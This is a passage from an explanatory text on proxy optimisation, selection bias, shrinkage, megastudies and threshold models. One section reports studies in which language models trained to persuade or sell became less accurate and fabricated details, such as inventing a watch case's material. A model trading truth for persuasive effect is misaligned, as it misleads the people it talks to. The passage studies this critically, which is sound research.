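| Stage | Exercise | Rest | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare time goes to exercise | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
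| User gives up 1 point of rest | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| User gives up 2 points of rest | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| User gives up all rest | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Exercise rises at every stage, so the app's figures show steady progress. The user gains at first because she had time to spare. After that, she gives up rest to exercise more, and each point of rest she gives up adds less exercise than the one before. The first adds 0.42 points, while the last adds only 0.08. Her best possible total was 6.64, with 3.32 points each of exercise and rest.

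If rest could go below zero, as it might for somebody who is making herself ill, the loss would be greater. With a lower bound of −5, exercise would end at 4.32 and true utility at −0.68. With a lower bound of −10, true utility would be −5.68. Exercise can never exceed 4.32 however little the user rests, so giving up more rest adds almost no exercise, and true utility can fall without limit, as in the theorem.

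### Neth's critique

Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains when proxies fail. Suppose the user starts with 2 points of each attribute instead of 3, for a total of 4. The app still ends with exercise at 4.25 and rest at 0, but she is slightly better off than when she started. The compactness condition holds in both cases because it does not depend on the starting point. The condition guarantees harm only when the lower bound of an uncounted attribute is low enough, which may not be true in practice.

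Compactness also excludes cases in which a proxy clearly does fail. It cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by replacing the user's utility with

U = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y))

This formula ranks every state in the same order as x + y, but its values all lie between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, yet the app still takes the user to the same bad result.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

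- *Minimal Balance:* in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one uncounted attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance:* some uncounted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which it is at its lower bound is worse than today.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result shows that optimising the proxy reduces every attribute it leaves out to its lower bound. The outcome must therefore fall short of the best possible if Minimal Balance holds, and must be worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. The user who starts with 3 points of each meets both conditions. The user who starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance, because exhausting herself leaves her better off, with 4.25 instead of 4.

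The criticism is a fair objection to using compactness as a general explanation, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do state the requirement about lower bounds in their theorem. Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. If today is better than any state without rest, and the app will eliminate rest, it follows immediately that the app does harm. But people can judge Actual Balance in a particular case. For example, a college can ask whether it would accept advising of the lowest possible quality in exchange for any number of filed forms.

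Both conditions also depend on a machine powerful enough to push its proxy to the maximum. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and do not show how quickly the damage arrives. A few texts each spring have little power over a student's life, and they may well do good without reaching the point where true utility starts to fall. A feed that chooses what a person sees for hours every day has much more power over that person's life.

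Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the machine from altering any attribute that the proxy leaves out, which is hard to do without a list of those attributes. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it counts whatever currently matters most. They measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources the increase uses:

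sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

When the user in the table has 4 points of exercise and 2 of rest, rest is four times as sensitive as exercise, so the app should switch to counting rest. If the machine wastes no resources, small steps of this kind are guaranteed to increase true utility. Neth objects that calculating sensitivity requires measuring true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot measure it. A more modest rule is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge when effects are delayed or outside events are responsible.

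### Training chatbots to change opinions

Optimisation in practice is much less thorough than in the theorem, so researchers have to measure its effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect was the difference in average opinion afterwards between people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them and a control group. The researchers also collected 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100, counting those above 50 as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional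 fact-checkers on a sample that both rated (correlation 0.84).

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some chatbots to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The researchers also fine-tuned chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested both methods on a small and a large version of Llama, an openly available language model.

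The table shows the results in percentage points, along with two other comparisons from the study.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Large Llama told to fabricate information instead of giving facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

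The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added an average of only 0.63 points for commercial models across two experiments.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, but the false claims do not seem to have caused the increase. Telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The number of factual claims mattered more, whether or not they were true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. It became more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The most likely explanation is that the training objective left out accuracy.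 The reward model scored replies only by how far they would move opinion, so more claims improved the score even if more of them were wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Each conversation would therefore contain between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

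Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The reward model reduced accuracy by a fairly small amount, much less than the difference in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed how the training of those two versions differed.

The study measured the accuracy of what the chatbots told people, but not whether people came to believe more falsehoods. Many of the opinions concerned policy, where there may be no correct answer. The participants were paid, and it isn't clear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. For conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later, which suggests that people hadn't changed their answers just to be polite.

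Hackenburg and colleagues published the study in *Science* later in 2025. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. If chatbots can now persuade better than these people, a developer who rewards them only for changing minds has a more powerful tool than in 2025.

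### Training sales pitches on simulated shoppers

It is easier to check whether a message sacrifices truth for persuasion when it sells a product, because the product description lists the features. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. They also trained the models to write election messages and social media posts. The training audience was 20 invented characters, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

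For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and each character commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most characters preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models head to head on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked every pitch for misrepresentation.

| Model | Training | Win rate above 50 per cent | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
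|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Preferred pitches | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches and comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches and comments | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

One product was a case for a sports watch. The untrained model did not say what the case was made of, but the model trained on comments advertised "soft and flexible silicone", although the description does not mention silicone. A fabricated detail like this raises the measure without advancing the goal, because the shopper prefers the pitch but does not get a better product.

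El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales accompanied by a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different versions of the training. The 6.3 per cent is a lead in head-to-head choices, not a change in sales. The 14 per cent is a relative increase from a low base, equal to roughly three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. Qwen's larger relative increase, 57 per cent, took it from about 9 misleading pitches in every 1,000 to about 14. Qwen gained almost nothing in popularity, so its extra misrepresentation can't have been a trade-off for greater success.

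Results on the other tasks were mixed. Qwen's social media posts gained 7.5 points in popularity with the simulated audience, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in election messages still increased on average, but disinformation in election messages did not.

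In one test, El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from the version trained with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the result with simulated shoppers. The training therefore seems to make the descriptions more appealing to human readers too, at least in what they say they would buy. El and Zou point out that real customers might recognise false claims and punish the seller, which could make deception less rewarding than it was in the simulation.

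Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence that training a model to influence people can reduce its accuracy, because it measured the opinions of thousands of real participants. El and Zou's results suggest that the same can happen in advertising, but the effect was small and depended on the model and the audience.

### Two quantities with the same name

A model can also miss the goal when its measure seems to be exactly what users asked for. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes cases in which a model's designers and users give the same name to different quantities. In its main example, from the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana helped develop models to advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, but another model trained on the same records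 learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Both the designers and the doctors spoke of a patient's risk of death. The designers meant the risk given the care that such patients had actually received, whereas the doctors needed to know the risk if every patient received the same care. If Y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, and Y(0) is the outcome under ordinary care, the two quantities are:

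designers' risk = E[Y | X = x]

doctors' risk = E[Y(0) | X = x]

Suppose that under ordinary care 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and 15 per cent of those with asthma. Intensive care cuts the asthmatics' death rate to 5 per cent, and the hospital gives it to all of them. A perfectly accurate model of the hospital's records will predict that asthmatics are half as likely to die as other patients. If the hospital used these predictions to decide whom to send home first, it would choose the asthmatics, and their death rate would rise to 15 per cent or more.

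Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. Correcting errors in the records would not remove it, because the deaths were recorded correctly. Tal argues that better data tend to strengthen the bias, since the low death rate among asthmatics is real. The usual accuracy tests do not detect it, because they compare the model's predictions with the same records. The job-centre models have the same bias when they underestimate the risk for people who used to get priority support.

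Recorded deaths are a proxy in the broad sense used here. Tal prefers to reserve the word for measures that differ in kind from the goal, such as the cost of a patient's care when the goal is to know how ill the patient is. Designers can sometimes fix that mismatch by choosing a better measure. But no hospital record shows how an asthmatic who went to intensive care would have fared without it, so designers have to infer this from what they know about how doctors assign treatment.

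Tal finds a precedent for this in metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the clock would show at zero density. Tal wants developers of medical software to likewise estimate how far records differ from the quantity doctors need, and to report their models' accuracy against that quantity.

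A college has an easier task than a hospital because it can send reminders to randomly chosen students, whereas a hospital could not withhold intensive care from asthmatics to improve its data.

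## Why the best-looking intervention disappoints

Even if a measure matches the goal exactly, a college that uses it to choose between messages can overestimate the effect of the one it picks. Suppose an analyst tests twenty versions of a reminder, each on its own random group of students, and every version raises on-time filing by 2 percentage points. The estimates have a standard error of 1 point, so most of them land between 1 and 3. The college adopts the version with the highest estimate. On average that estimate is about 3.9 points, but the message adds only 2.

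Picking the highest estimate introduces bias, even though each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. When all twenty messages are equally effective, the winner is the one whose group of students happened to have the best results. The extra 1.9 points are selection error, the first bracket in the accounting identity.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when someone picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate, without adjusting the estimates, that option will on average fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

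When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the general formula is

expected estimate of the winner = true effect + c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of options. It is 0.85 for three options, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Testing more messages therefore makes the disappointment worse, but slowly. Testing each message on four times as many students halves the standard error, and so halves the disappointment.

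Real differences between the options also reduce the disappointment. If one message added 10 points and the other nineteen added 2, the best message would almost always win, and its estimate would be about right on average. Smith and Winkler confirmed, in a correction to some of their figures, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Suppose the true effects of the twenty messages vary around 2 points with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate then averages 4.6 points and its true effect 3.3. The college is still disappointed, but on average it gains 1.3 points by choosing the winner instead of a random message.

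### Choosing for every subgroup

Targeting by estimated treatment effect repeats the problem in every subgroup, with noisier estimates. Suppose a text reminder adds 6 points for every kind of student, and a large trial estimates this average with a standard error of 0.6. If the analyst divides the students into twenty equal groups, each group has a twentieth of the data, so its standard error is about 2.7 points. The ten groups with the highest estimates will appear to gain about 8 points on average, and the other ten about 4. A college that texts only the first ten groups will expect a gain of about 8 points but get 6, and will leave out students who would have gained just as much.

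Personalising messages adds a second round of selection. If the analyst in the first example splits the students into ten groups and picks the best of the twenty messages for each, the standard error of each estimate rises from 1 point to 3.2. The winning message in a typical group will then have an estimated effect of 7.9 points. The personalised campaign looks twice as good as sending everyone the overall winner, although both would add exactly 2 points.

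The causal forest in the financial-aid experiment overstated the differences between students for the same reason.

### Retesting and shrinkage

The simplest correction is a fresh hold-out sample. The analyst chooses a message using one set of students, then estimates its effect on another set who had no influence on the choice. In the example with twenty equal messages, the second estimate will average 2 points. However, if the analyst creates the hold-out sample by splitting the original students in half, the standard error in each half rises to 1.4, so the choice becomes less reliable. The hold-out sample also works only once, because an analyst who rejects the winner for doing badly in it, then tries the runners-up in turn until one does well, is again picking the luckiest message.

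Shrinkage uses all the data for both purposes. It moves each estimate towards the average of the whole set, and moves the noisier ones further:

shrunken estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + standard error²)

In the original example all the true effects are equal, so their variance is zero and w is zero. The winner's estimate of 3.9 therefore shrinks to 2, its true effect. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, w is ½ and the winner's average estimate of 4.6 shrinks to 3.3, which also matches its average true effect.

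An analyst does not know how much the true effects vary, but can infer it from the spread of the estimates. If they vary no more than sampling error would produce, there is no sign that any message is better than the rest. The James–Stein method, in the version that shrinks towards the average, estimates w for k messages as

w = 1 − (k − 3) × standard error² ÷ S

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their average. A negative result counts as zero. With twenty equal messages and a standard error of 1, S averages 19. That gives a w of about 0.11, which turns 3.9 into 2.2.

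Shrinkage can also change which message wins. Suppose the average effect is 2 points and the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. A small test estimates one message's effect at 5 points, with a standard error of 2. A large test estimates another's at 4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The shrunken estimates are 2.6 and 3.6, so the college should choose the second message. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This broader family of methods estimates related quantities together and shrinks them in this way.

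Shrinkage can also help with a single trial if there are earlier trials to compare it with. *Meta-analysis with a single study* tested this on simulated trials. Among those with statistically significant results, the ordinary estimates overstated the effect size by an average of 0.21 on the scale used, while the shrunken estimates understated it by 0.01. However, shrinkage assumes that all the messages belong to a group with similar effects, so it also pulls the estimate for an exceptional message towards the average. Only a further trial can show that the original high estimate was right.

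### Many messages in one experiment

Behavioural scientists now run field experiments much like the imaginary one with twenty reminders. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time in one very large sample, with one objective outcome. In autumn 2020, a megastudy of nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers compared 22 text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. Every message did better than no message, and on average the texts raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points. The most successful one, which told people twice that they could get a flu shot and the second time that one was "waiting for you", raised it by 2.9 points.

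With about 30,000 people per message, chance alone would put the best of 22 equally good messages roughly half a point above the average. Luck therefore probably explains part of the winner's 0.9-point lead, but not all of it. Two other studies, one on flu vaccines and one on COVID-19 vaccines, also found benefits from similar wording. Messages that described the vaccine as already belonging to the patient also did better as a group, a result less exposed to the optimiser's curse because it averages over several messages. Duckworth and Milkman advise recommending the top treatment to policymakers but reducing its estimated effect with a method such as the James–Stein estimator.

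A gym experiment tested more programmes on far fewer people. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent, and that the best offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that dividing 61,293 participants among 54 conditions leaves little more than 1,000 in each. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits a week or more, and the largest effect was only 0.4. Only 13 of the 53 programmes were statistically distinguishable from any of the others. The experiment is good evidence that some of these programmes increase exercise, but much weaker evidence about which is best.

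An agency cannot avoid the problem by asking experts to choose the intervention. Impartial judges failed to predict which gym programmes would work best. In a later experiment with millions of CVS pharmacy patients, experts and the public expected free rides to vaccination appointments to help a lot. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* concluded that the rides were a poor investment, while reminders raised uptake of COVID-19 boosters by 1.05 percentage points.

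Duckworth and Milkman accept that megastudies have so far taught researchers little about what works best for whom, although large samples should in principle make it possible to match messages to people. One reason may be that splitting even 30,000 people per message into ten equal groups leaves only 3,000 in each.

### Selective publication

A megastudy reports results for every message it tested, including the ones that did worse than the best. A policymaker who picks an intervention from academic journals often can't see the unsuccessful trials, because researchers may never write up a trial that found no effect and journals may reject it if they do. Shrinking a published result towards the published average doesn't solve this, because the missing trials make that average too high as well.

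DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, could measure the difference because two American "nudge units", government-linked teams that test behavioural interventions, gave them the results of every trial the units had run. The units were the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team. After excluding unsuitable designs, the researchers compared 126 of the units' randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The sample sizes come from an earlier draft (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

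| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical test could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Small samples and selective publication make each other worse. A test that can reliably detect 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.2, so a positive estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds 4.4 points. If the true effect were 1.4 points, as in the nudge units, about one such trial in eleven would reach significance, and those that did would report an average effect of nearly 5.5 points. If journals printed only those trials, every published estimate would be at least three times too large, even if all the researchers had analysed their data honestly. The same selection would distort the nudge units' results little, because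 their tests need an estimate of only about 0.6 points to reach significance.

The journals show clear signs of such a filter. More than four times as many papers had a best result just above the usual significance threshold as just below it. The draft estimated that a trial without significant results had only about a 10 per cent chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the journals from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a large standard error of 1.9.

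According to the draft, publication bias could account for the whole difference between the two sets of trials. The published version attributes about 70 per cent of it to publication bias and most of the rest to differences between the interventions. Academic researchers more often met people in person or changed how a choice was laid out, while the nudge units relied heavily on letters and emails. The units did not repeat the journals' experiments, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of any particular published effect was luck. The 1.4-point average may understate what a government could achieve, because it includes all the messages tested and an agency can adopt the best one.

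Forecasts collected for the draft suggest that published results had shaped expectations. The median forecaster predicted an effect of 4 points for the nudge units, while people who ran nudges professionally predicted 1.95.

### Unusually responsive sites

An intervention can disappoint even when the first trials were large, honestly reported and correct. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines reports from the company Opower that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, electricity companies had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The reports cut electricity use by 1.7 per cent in the first ten trials, which included 508,000 households, and by an average of 1.26 per cent in the next 101.

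Sampling error was far too small to explain the fall. The early sites responded more, for reasons connected with why they joined early. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme sooner, and their customers also saved more. Many companies first sent the reports to households that used a lot of electricity and had more to cut, then extended them to others. Privately owned companies mostly joined later and got weaker results. Allcott does not consider any of this a mistake by the companies, since it makes sense to start with the most responsive customers when capacity is limited.

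In the accounting identity, this gap is distribution shift, not selection error, because a hold-out sample from the first ten sites would have confirmed the 1.7 per cent. Adjusting for household characteristics, such as electric heating and house size, did not help. Allcott used detailed records from the early sites to predict results at the later ones, and the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method. The larger error arose partly because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, which had been associated with bigger savings at the early sites. The predictions for individual sites were unrelated to the actual results.

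In a nationwide US programme, an error of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. Even so, predicting a site's result from randomised trials elsewhere was more accurate than estimating it from that site's own records without an experiment. An agency that wants to know how a message will work nationally therefore needs to run trials in places chosen at random, or at least places that were not the first to volunteer.

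### Tests on simulated people

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid the cost of all these trials. A designer can ask a model to play thousands of people, try every message on them and keep the one that works best. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested this approach with messages meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. It first used 15,000 simulated interactions to narrow seven persuasive strategies to four: describing concrete actions, appealing to morality, asking people to imagine their future selves, and letting the chatbot choose its own approach.

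They then tried these strategies on 1,129 American adults, a simulated copy of each based on that adult's characteristics, and 1,200 people invented from scratch. Each participant either read a fixed statement or talked with a chatbot for up to five rounds, and in some cases the chatbot tailored its replies to them. The table shows some of the average changes, converted to scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated copies | Invented people |
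|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |

The simulated people even changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they already used, by about 21 points for the copies and 17 for the invented people. One conversation cannot change past behaviour, and the real participants' answers hardly changed. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the language model was giving socially desirable answers.

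The simulation exaggerated every effect and did not rank the strategies correctly, so it was not a useful guide to which one to choose. For several outcomes, the strategies that scored higher with simulated people tended to score lower with real ones. This is weak evidence because each correlation rests on only four strategies and most were not statistically significant. The strategies also had such similar effects on real people that there was little difference to predict. The best result among real participants was a slight increase in intention to act from the future-self strategy in the tailored chat (p = 0.04), which could easily be due to chance given how many outcomes and strategies were compared.

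The study covers one subject and one short session. Chatbots moved real people's opinions much further in the British experiments on political persuasion. Simulation has also had some success. El and Zou's simulated shoppers predicted fairly well how much real people would prefer the trained sales pitches.

Choosing by simulation still has an error that more data cannot remove, which is the difference between the language model's behaviour and people's. More data from real students reduces the error in each estimate, but more simulated data only measures the model's behaviour more precisely. Suppose the difference varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 3 points. If twenty messages are equally good, the one that scores best in simulation will look, on average, 5.6 points better than it is, even after a million simulated conversations.

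The hold-out sample therefore has to consist of real people. An agency could use simulation to cut a hundred draft messages to ten and then run a randomised trial of those ten. Including a few low-ranked messages in the trial would show whether the simulation's ranking was better than chance.

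## How thresholds decide who changes

A college can learn from a trial which students its reminders prompted to file this spring. Whether the same students are the best ones to remind next spring depends partly on how close each of them is by then to filing without a reminder. When circumstances change, some students may no longer need a reminder, and others whom a reminder would not have swayed before may now file if they get one.

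### The latent-index model

Economists and statisticians often describe a yes-or-no choice with a latent-index model. Each person has an index, a level of motivation that nobody observes, and acts when it passes a line. A reminder raises the index a little, and so does a free afternoon, while a lost password lowers it. If the line is at zero, a person acts when

m + d + e > 0

Here m is the average distance of the person's group above the line (negative if the group is below it), d is the strength of the nudge (0 for people who don't get one), and e is random variation, meaning everything else that differs from one person or one day to the next.

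F(x) is the probability that the variation is less than x. If the variation is equally likely to go in either direction, a share F(m) of the group will act without a nudge and a share F(m + d) will act with one. The effect of the nudge is the difference:

effect = F(m + d) − F(m)

This difference equals the share of people who were below the line by less than d, and who therefore act only if prompted. Under a bell-shaped distribution, most people are close to their group's average, so the share is largest when that average is close to the line. The nudge is too small for most people in a group far below the line, while most people in a group far above it would act anyway.

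The formula fits the financial-aid experiment, in which students with intermediate chances of filing responded most. The simple model that Athey and colleagues found most useful there is a latent-index model with a logistic curve instead of a normal one, so it also assumes that a nudge shifts everyone's index by the same amount.

### A lift in circumstances

In this example, students in group A are on the line on average (m = 0), and those in group B are on average 1 below it (m = −1). The variation is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a reminder adds 0.2. Without reminders, 50 per cent of group A and 15.9 per cent of group B file on time. Reminders add 7.9 percentage points in group A and 5.3 in group B, so a college that can remind only one group should choose A.

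Now the government shortens the form, which lifts everyone by 1. Without a reminder, 84.1 per cent of Group A file, and a reminder adds only 4.4 points. Group B has moved up to the threshold, and a reminder adds 7.9 points. Group B is now the better target, although the reminder and the differences among students within each group have not changed.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the variation. When the standard deviation is small, the threshold is sharp because nearly everyone in a group switches at about the same point. The threshold blurs as the standard deviation grows. The table gives the gain from a reminder in percentage points.

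| Standard deviation | A before the lift | B before the lift | A after the lift | B after the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 28.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 28.8 |

With a standard deviation of 4, the college's choice of group makes little difference in either year. With a standard deviation of 0.25, choosing the right group matters far more, and so does keeping that choice up to date. If each group has 1,000 students, a college that keeps reminding group A after the lift gets almost no extra filings, whereas reminding group B would have brought 288. At a standard deviation of 1, the same mistake loses about 36 filings.

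A lift of 1 is large, but the ranking reverses once the lift passes 0.4. The effect peaks when a group is half a nudge below the line, which is −0.1 here, so the group nearer to that point gains more. Groups A and B are equally near it at a lift of 0.4, for every standard deviation in the table. But the standard deviation affects how much of group A's gain the college has lost by then. The gain falls from 7.9 points to 7.0 if the standard deviation is 1, and from 28.8 to 4.7 if it is 0.25. Sharper thresholds therefore make a fixed target less stable, even though the ranking reverses at the same lift.

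This loss counts as distribution shift in the accounting identity. The college could get some warning by tracking the filing rate among students who receive no reminders. At a standard deviation of 1, a lift of 0.4 would raise that rate in group A from 50 to 65.5 per cent. A change in the strength of the nudge can also reverse the ranking. If reminders pushed group B twice as hard as group A, B would gain 11.6 points before any lift and would be the better target from the start.

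### Outcome cut-offs

An outcome cut-off can produce the same pattern even when people's behaviour has no threshold. For example, a fitness app's reminders might add 1,000 steps a day among people who otherwise average 8,000, and 2,000 a day among people who otherwise average 4,000. In both groups, daily totals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps. The company counts a success whenever someone reaches the daily target. The table shows how many extra successes the reminders produce per 100 people.

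| Daily target | People averaging 8,000 steps | People averaging 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 6,000 | 9.2 | 34.1 |

The formula above applies, with m equal to the group's average minus the target. Raising the target by 1,000 steps therefore has the same effect on the count as starting everyone 1,000 steps lower. Extra steps that don't take anyone across the target don't change the count. With a target of 10,000, the 8,000-step group looks seven times as responsive as the 4,000-step group, although its members walk only half as many extra steps. If the company lowers the target to 6,000, the 4,000-step group looks far better, even though nobody walks any differently.

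Schools faced the same problem when governments began to judge them by the share of pupils who reached a required standard. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied two such reforms in the Chicago public schools, one introduced by the district in 1996 and the other by the federal No Child Left Behind law in 2002. After both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among those with the lowest attainment. The required standard also varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that when it changed, schools shifted their attention towards pupils near the new standard.

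The teachers in Chicago found the pupils near the passing line without a machine-learning model. A model that chose pupils for tutoring to maximise the number of extra passes would probably favour the same pupils. It would learn partly from the passing standard, so its choices would become out of date whenever officials changed that standard.

### Exam scores raised to the pass mark

Schools can also raise the number of passes without any change in what pupils know. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines New York's Regents exams, which students must pass in five core subjects to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100. The scores that mattered most were 55, which counted towards the lowest diploma, and 65, which counted towards the standard one. For most of the study period, teachers at a student's own school graded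 the papers, and official guidelines required them to regrade maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

No record shows which scores a teacher altered, so Dee and colleagues estimated the number from the distribution of scores:

1. They counted the papers at each score.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to those counts, leaving out the range around each pass mark in which a teacher could have turned a fail into a pass.
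3. They measured how far the real counts fell short of the curve just below the pass mark, and how far they exceeded it at the mark or just above.
4. They averaged the shortfall and the excess.

The shortfall of scores just below the mark was always similar in size to the excess just above it, as expected if teachers had moved papers across the mark. On this estimate, between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or roughly 6 per cent of all core exams. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

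Manipulation depended on how much the passing mark mattered and on the opportunity to change scores. The excess of scores at 55 shrank while the state was phasing out the diploma that required only 55. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop regrading papers that had just failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. The next year it moved grading to teachers from other schools, and manipulation disappeared.

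Black and Hispanic students and those with weaker records were more likely to have a score raised, largely because their scores were more often close to a pass mark. The differences mostly vanished among students who were equally close to one. In the latent-index model, two groups can likewise differ in their average response to a nudge just because one has more people near the threshold.

School ratings and teachers' bonuses did not explain the manipulation. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. They compared students before and after the reforms to see whether raising scores helped. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but cut the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. They think a raised score kept some students from dropping out, while others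 missed the chance to retake an introductory course and learn it properly.

Counting passes would treat both kinds of student as successes. The comparison could not capture every effect, because schools may teach differently when they know that teachers will pass papers that fall just below the mark.

### Groups in which people watch one another

In the examples so far, one student's decision doesn't influence another's, but people often wait to see what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person does. He used these thresholds to calculate how many people would eventually join an action such as a riot or a strike.

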